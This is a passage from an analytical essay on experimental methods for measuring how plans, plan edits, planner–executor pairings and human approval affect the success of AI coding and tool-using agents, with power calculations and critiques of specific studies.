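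Researchers can also test whether their adjustment worked. Murray, Claggett and colleagues (2020), in *Adherence-adjustment in placebo-controlled randomized trials*, suggest checking that adherence to the placebo is no longer associated with the outcome. For agents, the equivalent of a placebo would be a plan step that can't affect the result, such as writing the name of the current phase in a scratch file. If agents that kept up these notes still succeeded more often after the adjustment, the adjustment must have left some confounding. Steps that have no effect may be hard to find, though. The summary step that Liu and colleagues added to the plan came after the repair was finished and should have been harmless, yet DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed calls on 413 issues under that plan.

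## Removing and rewriting the plan

An experimenter can assign a plan to each run instead of observing which runs keep to their plan. The executor, tasks and scaffold stay the same, and only the text of the plan changes. Every task appears under every plan, so hard tasks can't be concentrated in one group as they can in correlational data.

Liu and colleagues removed and rewrote the plans given to their four coding models. Their scaffold enforced none of the plans, so every version was only advice. Removing the plan therefore measures its information value, and editing it measures the difference in information value between two plans. Neither comparison measures the adherence cost, but both show how much a plan's content changes the score without enforcement.

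### Dropping, adding and moving phases

In the runs without a plan, the agent received only the issue description and an instruction to change the code to meet its requirements. One edited plan left out the reproduction phase, and another left out validation. A third told the agent to run the repository's existing tests at the start and end, and a fourth told it to summarise its changes before submitting. The table shows how success changed relative to the standard plan.

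| Plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop | Largest drop |
| Without reproduction | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop | Substantial drop |
| Without validation | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop | Lowest success of the four |
| With existing tests | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop | Very low success |
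| With a summary | Little change | Little change | Little change | Substantial drop |

The DeepSeek-R1 column is poor evidence about planning, because malformed tool calls ended so many of that model's runs under the edited plans.

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small lost little performance without a plan, but clearly more when the plan lacked only the reproduction phase. This is the best support for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Both models wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that listed the other three phases. They seem to have skipped the step because the plan omitted it. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without the validation phase, which it normally uses to catch wrong patches and improve them.

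The conclusion doesn't fit every model, though. DeepSeek-V3's success fell substantially without a plan but only slightly when the plan left out the validation phase, which the model tends to skip anyway when it has no plan. An incomplete plan probably does the most harm when it omits a step the executor would otherwise have taken. A study that bound GPT-5 mini to a plan with no validation phase would find a large total drop in success, but the same plan lowers success even when it is only advice.

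Adding sensible steps didn't help either. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran the existing tests unprompted, so the instruction changed little. DeepSeek-V3 did not, and it performed worse when the plan began with that step. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output led the model to focus on repairing the test environment rather than finding the bug.

The last edit put the patch before the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 often complied and resolved 196 issues, up from 191. Devstral-small still mostly wrote its test first, but its success fell moderately, as did GPT-5 mini's. Models don't always follow an edited plan, so the drop for Devstral-small can't simply be the effect of working in the new order.

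### What an agent does without a plan

Models still follow a workflow when the prompt contains no plan. Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in most runs, with some extra steps in between. GPT-5 mini followed much of the same sequence but often left out reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly read some files and then wrote a patch. Liu and colleagues attribute these habits to training, where the models may have seen many similar workflows.

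Removing the plan therefore compares the instructed plan with the one a model has internalised. For Devstral-small the two are nearly the same, so its small drop doesn't show that the four phases contribute little. The DeepSeek models, whose habits differ most from the standard plan, had the largest drop without it, even though they had followed it less closely than Devstral-small.

This also changes what the total cost means, because S(none) depends on what the executor learned in training. As developers train models on more tasks of this kind, the no-plan score should rise, and the same approved plan will appear to have a higher total cost. Part of that increase would come from the executor's better habits when working without a plan, even if binding it to the plan reduced performance by the same amount as before.

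### Issues solved only without a plan

Each model also solved some issues without a plan that it had failed to solve with one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues then kept only the issues on which three runs of the standard plan all had the same outcome, which reduced the counts to between 4 and 16.

When they read these remaining runs, they found a common pattern. Under the standard plan, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before patching it but wrote a faulty test. It then patched the code repeatedly without ever satisfying the test. Without a plan, the same model skipped reproduction and wrote a correct patch. If this is right, the plan did harm by requiring a step the model couldn't do well. A branch such as "if you can't write a valid test in two attempts, go on to the patch" might have prevented this.

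Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model saw the correct fix during training. The agent without a plan could then write the fix from memory, while the agent following the plan got stuck on its own test. On a new bug, the model would have no fix to remember, and the advantage of having no plan might disappear.

The counts themselves are weak evidence that the plan hindered the models, because repeating the standard plan could also solve issues that the first run missed. GPT-5 mini had 96 issues whose outcome varied over three runs of the standard plan. The runs on each of these issues must have split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. Two runs therefore disagreed on 64 issues on average. If each run solved half of those, repeating the plan would have solved 32 issues that the first run missed. The next table gives this figure for each model.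 Its last column comes from the plan without a validation phase.

| Model | Solved only without a plan | Expected from repeating the standard plan | Solved only without a plan, stable issues | Solved only without the validation phase, stable issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 32 | 4 | 7 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 63 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 58 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 70 | 7 | 1 |

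No model solved many more new issues without a plan than it would probably have solved by trying the same plan again. Limiting the comparison to stable issues only partly controls for chance, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving an issue will still fail three times in a row about half the time. In the runs in the last column, the agents validated their patches even though the plan no longer mentioned validation, so Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to remaining chance. For three of the four models, these gains outnumber the gains from having no plan.

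Faulty tests are still a plausible explanation for some of the 31 stable issues, because the evidence for it comes from reading the runs as well as counting them. The total of 21,120 runs exactly matches three runs of the standard plan and one of every other version. Several more no-plan runs on those issues would show whether the advantage persists.

### Two opposite plans and a shared default

An agent's default behaviour can also hide how strongly it responds to a plan. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) studied this by giving agents pairs of plans with opposite priorities. They used 160 tasks: 96 from a simulated retailer's customer service, 28 from an airline's, and 36 from AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications such as email, banking and travel booking. Each task had two useful lookups, A and B, which the agent could make in either order without changing any records.

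The two plans in a pair were identical except for one passage about which lookup came first. In a hotel task, for example, one plan began with the ratings of some Paris hotels and the other with their prices, a difference of one word. A third condition had no plan. Each task had two wordings, and for each wording Li and colleagues ran each plan twice and the no-plan condition once, with two models, for 3,200 short runs in total. Each run stopped when the agent made either lookup or did something else that ended the test, such as replying without using a tool.

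Let p(A-first), p(B-first) and p(none) be the shares of runs that looked up A under each condition. Three differences follow:

- D = p(A-first) − p(B-first), the effect of switching from one plan to the other
- R = p(A-first) − p(none), the effect of having the A-first plan instead of no plan
- G = p(none) − p(B-first), the gap between the default and the B-first plan

Adding R and G cancels p(none), so D = R + G. R can therefore be close to zero while D is very large. This happens whenever the agent would have chosen A anyway.

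This happened when GPT-5.6 Luna worked on the retail tasks. It looked up A in 90.89% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan lowered that rate by 5.99 points, while replacing it with the B-first plan lowered it by 90.63. G is the difference, 84.64 points. Someone who tested only the removal might conclude that the model hardly responds to plans, a mistake that Li and colleagues call the default trap.

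The same person would have seen a very different result after removing the B-first plan. Luna looked up B in 94.01% of runs with that plan and 2.60% with no plan, a difference of 91.41 points. The A-first plan could add at most 15.1 points, because Luna already looked up A in 84.90% of runs with no plan. Across the three sets of tasks and two models, switching plans changed how often the models chose A by 67 to 99 points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24.

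The same ambiguity affects adherence scores. Luna's runs under the A-first plan would score highly for adherence, but most of them would have proceeded the same way without the plan.

### A default that depends on the order of a list

Li and colleagues then tested where the default came from. They used 40 retail and airline tasks in which the agent sees a list of a customer's orders or reservations, and let A be the first record and B the last. They reversed the list in half of the runs and changed nothing else. They ran each condition three times with each of three models, for a total of 2,160 runs.

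Reversing the list lowered the share of no-plan runs that looked up A by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. For Luna on the retail tasks, the share fell from 96.7% to zero. Without a plan, the agents apparently opened whichever record was near the top. Switching plans changed the share of runs that looked up A by 96.7 to 100 points with the list in either order. Reversing the list therefore raised the measured effect of removing Luna's A-first plan on the retail tasks from 3.3 points to 100, although the model, the plan and the customer's records stayed the same.

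A no-plan baseline can thus depend on details that nobody would think to report. If one of the two records had contained the information needed for the task, reversing the list might also have changed the free agent's success rate, and therefore how much the plan appeared to reduce performance.

Removing a plan also removes text that has nothing to do with its steps. In an experiment with 3,240 runs, Li and colleagues gave some agents a plan that stated no priority and contained only the surrounding guidance and a neutral reminder. With this plan, GPT-5.4 mini looked up A 26.7 percentage points more often on the airline tasks than with no plan, though the 95% interval was wide (8.3 to 46.7 points). In the opposite test, agents received only the sentence stating the priority. Switching that sentence moved the choice of A by 86.7 to 100 points on the retail and airline tasks, so most of the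 control over that choice didn't require a full plan.

### Control over actions and success on whole tasks

To test whether this control affects results, Li and colleagues had agents work through 40 tasks to the end. Three models attempted each task three times with each of the two plans and three times with no plan, for a total of 1,080 runs. The second column below gives the effect of switching plans on the agent's first choice, and the other columns give success rates.

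| Tasks and model | Effect of switching plans (points) | No plan | A-first plan | B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| Retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.9 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 94.9 | 61.5% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
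| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.7 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Success rates with a plan differed from those without one by between −19.4 and +8.3 points. For the retail and airline tasks, every 95% interval includes zero. Li and colleagues calculated no intervals for the AgentDojo tasks because these came from only four simulated environments. The largest loss was in the group where the plans had the least control over the first choice, perhaps because the plan stayed in view and affected later steps.

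These results don't rule out that following a plan lowers performance. Li and colleagues chose tasks where the agent could do the two lookups in either order, so an agent that starts with the less useful one can still do the other. A plan that rules out an action could lower performance far more. The samples are also too small to exclude sizeable effects. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini did 6.7 points worse with the B-first plan than with the A-first plan, with an interval from −22.2 to +6.7.

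Success rates also don't measure the extra tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, that a plan can add. Gemini solved 30.8% of the airline runs both without a plan and with the A-first plan, but it used 47.5% more tokens with the plan.

When a plan strongly controls an executor, the adherence cost is close to zero however bad the plan is, because the executor would almost always follow the plan even if it weren't bound to it. The executor in the two-module example, which followed any advice it got, is an extreme case. But the experiments measured control only at the first choice, so they can't show how often an agent would depart from its plan later in a task, where binding could make a larger difference.

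### Differences between identical runs

Chance can affect all of these comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared runs of the standard plan with each other using McNemar's test, which uses only the issues that one run solved and the other didn't, and tests whether one run solved significantly more of them. They found significant differences even though the runs had identical settings. GPT-5 mini's runs differed on about 64 issues, so a split of 40 to 24 would be significant, a difference of 16 issues or about 3 percentage points.

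Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the agents are nondeterministic, but the cause may be something more troublesome that affected a whole run, such as an update to a hosted model or a fault in the test environment. McNemar's test already allows for independent random variation on each issue, so only about one in twenty pairs of identical runs should differ significantly. A higher rate probably has a run-wide cause. A researcher who runs one plan this week and another next week could mistake a run-wide change for an effect of the plan. Li and colleagues reduced this risk in their later experiments by shuffling the models, plans and repeats into a single schedule.

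Chance alone can change a benchmark score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups through SWE-bench Verified ten times each, for 60,000 runs on individual tasks. Within each set-up, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. In one example at that setting, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

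Chance matters most on borderline tasks. *AgentLens*, a 2026 evaluation of coding agents, ran one set-up five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Repeating those 16 would reveal much more about a plan's effect than repeating the rest.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the true success rates under two plans are both close to 50% and differ by 5 points. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call the power of the test, and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each plan gets its own independent set of runs, the number needed per plan is

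n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and δ is the difference between them. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power, and their sum squared is about 7.85. Near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 runs per plan.

Testing both plans on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each task, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both agents. The difference is 1 if only the first plan succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. If q is the share of tasks on which only one plan succeeds, the variance of this difference is q − δ², or about q. With q = 0.15, the researcher needs 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 470 tasks.

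The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be just about enough if the runs disagreed on 15% of tasks, but that rate may be optimistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), which near 50% success means disagreement on about 25% of tasks. That would require about 785 tasks. Figures from Liu and colleagues suggest that even two runs of the same plan disagreed on about 13% of issues for GPT-5 mini and about 28% for DeepSeek-R1, which would require roughly 400 and 880 tasks respectively.

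A researcher who can't find more tasks can run the available ones repeatedly. This averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative. In an extreme case, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs of each set-up on a single coding task. That many runs can measure the variation on that task precisely, but they don't show how the set-ups would perform on another task.

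Repeating runs should work well for testing plan edits, because the same tasks will usually be hard for a model under either plan. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the uncertainty from individual answers. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at typical to high levels of variation, detecting a 5-point difference takes two or three passes through the 500 tasks for each set-up, or 1,000 to 1,500 runs. Their estimate covers only random variation between runs on those particular tasks.

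All these numbers are correct only if the tasks are independent. Bugs in the same software project often aren't, since a plan that suits one may suit the others. Suppose tasks come in groups of ten, and the plan's effects on two tasks in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the number of tasks needed rises from 470 to almost 900. Miller found a much larger increase on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

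Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. Li and colleagues' 1,080 full runs covered only 40 tasks, and each airline success rate comes from 13 tasks attempted three times each. One more success raises such a rate by 2.6 points, which is the whole difference between Gemini's results with the B-first plan and with no plan. For the retail and airline tasks, Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole customers, which kept each customer's tasks and repeats together.

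Researchers need even more data to show that a plan affects one model more than another, as Liu and colleagues suggest when they contrast the DeepSeek models with GPT-5 mini. Such a difference between two effects is called an interaction. If a researcher splits N independent runs evenly between two plans, the difference in success rate has a variance of 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single run. To estimate an interaction, the researcher must split the same N runs evenly among four combinations of model and plan. With N/4 runs, each combination's success rate has a variance of 4σ²/N. The interaction combines all four rates, so its variance is 16σ²/N.

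The standard error is therefore twice as large, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times the sample. For 5 points, that means about 12,560 independent runs in total instead of 3,140. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), assumes they are half the size, which multiplies the required sample by four again.

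## Exchanging planners and executors

An agent that does badly with a plan may have a weak planner, a weak executor or both. Researchers can tell these apart by replacing one model at a time while keeping the tasks and budget the same. Any systematic difference in success then comes from the plans if the planner was replaced, or from what each executor does with the same plans if the executor was replaced.

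A stronger executor also does better without a plan, so exchanging executors changes the baseline result as well as the result with a plan. Most of these experiments give the plan as advice, so they measure how useful the plan's information is, not the performance cost of adhering to it.

### Four pairings under the same rule

Suppose the executor must follow the plan in every bound run, and a run succeeds only if the plan is sound and the executor carries it out correctly. A strong planner writes sound plans for 90% of tasks and a weak planner for 50%. A strong executor carries out 90% of sound plans correctly and a weak one 70%. With no plan, the strong executor completes 80% of the tasks and the weak one 40%. The success rate of each planner-executor pair in bound runs is the planner's rate of sound plans multiplied by the executor's rate of carrying them out correctly.

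| | Weak executor (40% with no plan) | Strong executor (80% with no plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong planner | 63% when bound, total cost −23 points | 81% when bound, total cost −1 point |
| Weak planner | 35% when bound, total cost 5 points | 45% when bound, total cost 35 points |

A researcher who tested only the strong planner with the weak executor would report that binding an agent to a plan raises success by 23 points, while one who tested only the weak planner with the strong executor would report that it lowers success by 35 points.

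Neither number is the adherence cost. Measuring that requires a run in which the executor sees the plan but may ignore it. Suppose the weak executor scores 60% in such a run with the strong planner's plans. The plans' information value is then 20 points and the adherence cost is −3 points, so nearly all of the gain comes from the plans' content. If the strong executor scores 78% when it may ignore the weak planner's plans, their information value is −2 points and the adherence cost is 33 points, so nearly all of the loss comes from the requirement to follow them.

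One exchange isn't enough, because a planner's effect measured with one executor doesn't carry over to another. In the table, replacing the weak planner with the strong one adds 36 points for the strong executor but only 28 for the weak one. Zambrano and colleagues dealt with this by testing all nine pairings of three models on web tasks. Mixed pairs generally did better than pairs in which one model did both jobs. GPT-4.1 mini seemed better at writing plans and Gemini 2.5 Flash at choosing individual actions, so a single ranking of the models by overall ability would have been a poor guide to their performance in each role.

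### One executor with plans from different models

Thangarajah and colleagues kept the executor fixed and changed the source of its plans. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, running in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. In the runs without a plan, it received only the issue description. In the others, a planner first explored the code and wrote a repair plan, and the executor received the plan with a request to follow it. No software enforced the plan, so the gains below are information values.

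| Source of the plan | Issues solved | Gain over no plan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% | |
| The executor itself | 48.2% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-480B, a larger open model | 49.2% | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% | 11.4–13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 15.0 |

Opus has two scores because Claude Code may by default pass small jobs, such as finding files, to a lighter model. Opus scored 56.0% with this default and 54.2% when every planning call had to use Opus. Sonnet scored the same under both settings.

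Thangarajah and colleagues write that the 15-point gain is "attributable solely to plan quality", because the executor, scaffold version and benchmark were the same throughout. But only the runs with a plan began with up to 500 turns of exploration. The researchers correctly point out that this planning phase made no changes to the code, so it added no extra attempts at a repair. Even so, finding the faulty code is a large part of repairing it, and an executor that starts with the right file names has more of its 100 turns left for the patch.

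The runs in which the executor wrote its own plan give some idea of how much this matters. The same model did both jobs in those runs, so their 5.4-point gain must come from the extra exploration, from writing down a plan before acting, or from chance. Comparing Sonnet's plans with the executor's own plans is a fairer test of what a better planner adds, because both had a planning phase with the same limit. The difference is 9.6 points, or about two thirds of the total gain. Part of it could still come from exploration if Sonnet used more of the 500 turns.

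Someone deciding whether to pay for a better planner can reasonably count the planner's discoveries as part of the quality of its plan. But this puts the free-acting baseline at a disadvantage, because the free agent never had a chance to make the same discoveries. A better control would give the free agent the same exploration phase and let it keep its notes without writing a plan. If it then solved about 48% of the issues, exploration alone could explain what the executor gained from planning for itself.

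The order of the planners is less certain than the overall gain. Each score comes from one attempt per issue, and one percentage point is five issues. Qwen3-480B's plans led to only five more solved issues than the executor's own plans, which only weakly supports the claim that plan quality rises with the planner's capability. Sonnet's lead over Opus is 9 to 18 issues. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may write plans that are too demanding for a 30B executor, or that Sonnet's style suits Claude Code better. Either could be true, but Bjarnason and colleagues found enough variation between identical runs that the lead could be chance.

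A plan's value also changes when the executor improves. Thangarajah and colleagues trained the same executor on 576 of another model's successful runs, all of which had begun with a plan. After training, the executor solved 52.8% of the issues with no plan and 55.8% with its own plan, so its own plan added 3.0 points, compared with 5.4 before training. If it still solved 57.8% with Sonnet's plans, the information value of those same plans would have fallen from 15 points to 5. Some of the executor's improvement may come from greater familiarity with the scaffold.

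### Good plans with bad results

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined how often an executor fails with a plan that experts consider good. In the study, 248 people each worked through six simulated tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan for each task, then turned each main step into one call to a simulated service.

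The participants were in four groups. Two groups could edit the plan before the assistant began, and the other two had to use it as written. Within each pair, one group could correct the assistant's actions during execution. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered all the requirements and gave all the necessary details.

The plan had the top rating in 717 cases, but the result was wrong in 235 of these (33%). In about half of the failures, the assistant chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

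The success rates for the separate tasks imply that roughly 200 of the 235 failures came from the trip to Japan. The plan for that task had a perfect rating, but when the assistant had to choose among several suggested itineraries, it often picked one that didn't match the request. When the participant could change neither the plan nor the actions, the assistant succeeded in only 6% of runs on this task, compared with 95% for the top-rated alarm plan and 98% for the top-rated flight plan. With different tasks, the overall failure rate could therefore have been far below or above one third.

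The ratings and results had a correlation of 0.40 across all runs. This isn't good evidence that better plans lead to more success, because everyone who couldn't edit the plan received the same one for a given task, so the rating mostly identified the task. The credit card plan was rated only 3, yet the assistant succeeded with it in 78% of the runs without user involvement. Comparing that plan with the trip plan would suggest that better plans do much worse.

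The participants' edits had mixed effects. The original currency plan put two trades into one step, and the assistant always missed one because it could take only one action per step. Some participants noticed this and split the step, which raised success from zero to 10–13%. But on the three tasks whose plans were already perfect, editing lowered the average rating from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When participants could not correct the actions, editing the alarm plan lowered success from 95% to 75%.

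An approver's edits matter in any experiment on approved plans, because the executor may be bound to a different plan from the one the planner wrote. If the edits break a good plan and the executor follows the edited version faithfully, the loss is plan shortfall. Researchers who compare only final success rates could easily mistake that loss for a cost of adherence.

### Why a judge's score doesn't fix the problem

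Researchers can control for differences in plan quality by comparing runs whose plans a language model rated similarly, but only if the ratings track what makes a plan succeed. Oota and colleagues had Gemma-4-26B rate agents' plans for 134 household tasks in ALFWorld on a scale from 0 to 3. Within each combination of model and plan type, the correlation between rating and success was between −0.06 and 0.18, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3% (0.18²) of the variation in success.

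The type of plan with the highest average rating wasn't the most successful. With DeepSeek-V4, plans that the agent revised after each step had an average rating of 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while plans from a search procedure averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. However, the search procedure had more attempts, because it carried out several candidate plans and kept the best result. Enforcement also differed between types of plan. The correlations within each type are better evidence because they avoid both problems.

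Plan quality may still matter despite the low correlations. Most of the average ratings were between 2.4 and 2.9, which leaves little variation that could correlate with anything. The judge may also have given higher ratings to plans that read well than to plans that suited the executor. In either case, adjusting for the rating removes little of the confounding.

A simple model shows how much remains. Suppose the bound runs had worse plans than the runs used for comparison, and let the reliability be the share of the variation in ratings within each group that reflects real differences in plan quality. If success depends linearly on quality and the judge's errors are random, then:

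remaining bias = original bias × (1 − reliability)

If the worse plans lower success by 10 points and the ratings have a reliability of 0.3, adjusting for the ratings removes 3 points of bias, and the study still reports the other 7 as part of the adherence cost. Giving every executor the same plan twice, once as advice and once as a binding instruction, avoids this bias without ratings because plan quality can't differ between the two runs.

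### Changing the executor

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of planners and executors on 84 tasks from AgentDojo. They built their benchmark, *PEAR*, mainly to study attacks on such systems, but also measured success on ordinary tasks, running each pairing five times. For three pairs of models, they tested all four combinations of planner and executor.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger model in both roles | Only the executor is weaker | Only the planner is weaker | Weaker model in both roles |
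|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The GPT results support this strongly. The weaker executor made no clear difference, while pairing the weaker planner with the stronger executor lowered success by more than 21 points. Both changes lowered success for the Gemini pair, but the weaker planner had the larger effect. For the DeepSeek pair, the differences were only a few points, and the weaker executor did slightly more harm.

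The planner in PEAR had more influence than the author of a fixed plan would have, because it could inspect the simulated environment, read the executor's results and write new instructions. A weak planner could therefore make many mistakes in one task. PEAR also has no runs without a planner, so its results show how much success depended on the planner, but not whether either executor would have done better alone.

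The Gemini results show that the executor can also matter a great deal, perhaps partly because weaker models often fail to follow written guidance. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, studied this with skills, which are documents of reusable instructions given to an agent with a task. A skill is usually more general than a plan, but both guide the executor. Among the weak models' runs that still failed with a skill, 86% violated a requirement in the skill.

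This figure comes from 103 task-skill pairs that the researchers selected from 607. They mostly chose pairs where the skill helped frontier models by at least 10 points, and by at least 10 points more than it helped weak models. The selection therefore explains some of the gap between the models, especially since each model tried each task only once with the skill and once without. Over all 607 tasks, skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear pattern by capability. The 86% describes how weak models fail when a skill helps only stronger ones, but doesn't measure how often such cases occur.

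Yang and colleagues then had a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrite the skills for weaker executors. The average score of three weak models rose from 0.29 to 0.39. In one example, an executor had to recalculate a spreadsheet using a command that began with "python". When the skill had only been reworded, the executor got the error "command not found" and stopped. With more detailed guidance, which included an instruction to try "python3" if the first command was missing, it finished the task. A stronger executor might have tried that unprompted. The best plan of a given form therefore depends on the executor, and a plan that is ideal for a strong model may leave out something a weak one needs.

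Executors can also succeed by departing from an incomplete plan. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a manager and GPT-5 mini as a worker on 200 issues from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software issues. The manager couldn't see the code. It asked the worker to investigate specific questions, wrote a plan from the worker's reports and reviewed the patches. The pair solved 62% of the issues, Sonnet alone solved 60% and GPT-5 mini alone solved 51%.

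The 11-point gain over GPT-5 mini can't be attributed entirely to the manager's plans, because the worker also had several sessions per issue and feedback on its patches. When the manager reviewed patches but wrote no plans, the pair solved 53%. When GPT-5 mini managed another copy of itself, the pair solved 21 of 50 issues, while a single copy solved 22. That pair used about five times as many tokens as the single copy, so extra sessions alone don't seem to help much. With only 50 issues, though, a moderate gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

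On one issue in an earlier version of the system, the worker succeeded only because it added a parameter, start_line, that the plan left out. The manager couldn't have included it, because none of the worker's reports had mentioned it. Liu also compared different instructions for the worker on 50 issues. When the worker had to follow the plan exactly from the start, it solved 26 issues and produced no patch for 8. When it could adapt the plan on the first attempt and had to follow corrections exactly after that, it solved 32 and always produced a patch.

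### When the approver is less capable than the agent

When people approve the plans of an AI system more capable than they are, the same strong model may both write the plan and carry it out. If they accept every plan unchanged, the relevant pairing is a strong planner with a strong executor. But they may reject steps they don't understand, ask for a more familiar method or add mistakes of their own, which moves the plan closer to one they could have written themselves. The most important pairing for human approval is therefore a strong executor that must follow a plan a weaker planner has written or changed.

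In the invented example, replacing the strong planner's plans with the weak planner's lowers the strong executor's success from 81% to 45% under the same rule. If the strong planner's plans were the best available, the whole 36-point drop is plan shortfall. Better review or a more readable plan might recover some of it, whereas loosening the rule would also remove some of the protection that approval provides.

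PEAR contains pairings of this kind, with a model in place of the human. It compares executors working with a copy of themselves as the planner and with a weaker planner. GPT-5 mini scored about 21 points lower with GPT-5 nano as its planner, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 31 points lower with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These losses may not carry over to human approval, since the weaker model wrote the instructions instead of reviewing a stronger model's plan. Liu cites some contrary evidence, a study in which systems with weaker coordinators and stronger subordinate agents did up to 31% better on certain benchmarks than systems of equally capable agents.

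He and colleagues tested real people, but with an agent that was probably less capable than most of them. Even so, the participants often failed to notice bad plans. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones to produce the right outcome. Flaws in a more capable system's plans might be even harder to spot.

Approvers may also accept most plans. Thangarajah and colleagues mention a deployment at the software company Atlassian in which engineers approved 82% of an AI planner's plans for 663 real issues. If people approve plans with few changes, approval should do little harm to plan quality, but it may not catch many mistakes. Format could also matter, because Zambrano and colleagues found that Gemini did especially well in both roles when its plans were in pseudocode, which isn't designed to be easy for people to read. Rewriting such a plan for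 an approver could make it less useful to the executor.

A direct experiment would have a strong model write a plan and a less capable person or model approve, reject or edit it. The strong model would then do each task bound to the original plan and again bound to the approved one, under the same adherence rule. The difference in performance between these runs would measure how approval changed the plan's quality. Comparing the approved-plan run with a run without a plan would give the total cost, and comparing it with a run with the approved plan as advice only would give the adherence cost.

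### Building a reference plan

To separate plan shortfall from commitment cost, researchers need the best plan of a given form. Nobody knows that plan for a real task, so they need a substitute, called a reference plan here. It should be as good as possible but must contain only information a planner could have had before acting.

One way to get such a plan is to write down the steps of a run that solved the task. This guarantees that the steps can work, but the plan may include an answer that the agent discovered only during the run. In the two-module example, the agent has already read the logs by the time it solves the task, so a plan based on its run always names the right module. An executor bound to these plans would always succeed, so the perfect log reader's commitment cost would appear to be zero instead of 40 points.

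Using only solved runs also excludes tasks that no run solved. Thangarajah and colleagues kept only successful runs for their training data and acknowledge that this favours easier issues. Reference plans selected the same way would provide little evidence about hard tasks, where surprises may be most common and sticking to a plan may reduce performance most.

An expert could write the plan instead, using only the information available to the planner and without seeing the accepted patch or the hidden tests. In a study by He and colleagues, each task had a correct sequence of actions for grading the assistant, but such a sequence is an answer key, so it would be unsuitable as a reference plan. An expert may also omit steps that seem obvious, like trying "python3" when "python" is missing. It would help to test the expert's style of plan on separate tasks with the same executor and revise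 it before the real experiment.

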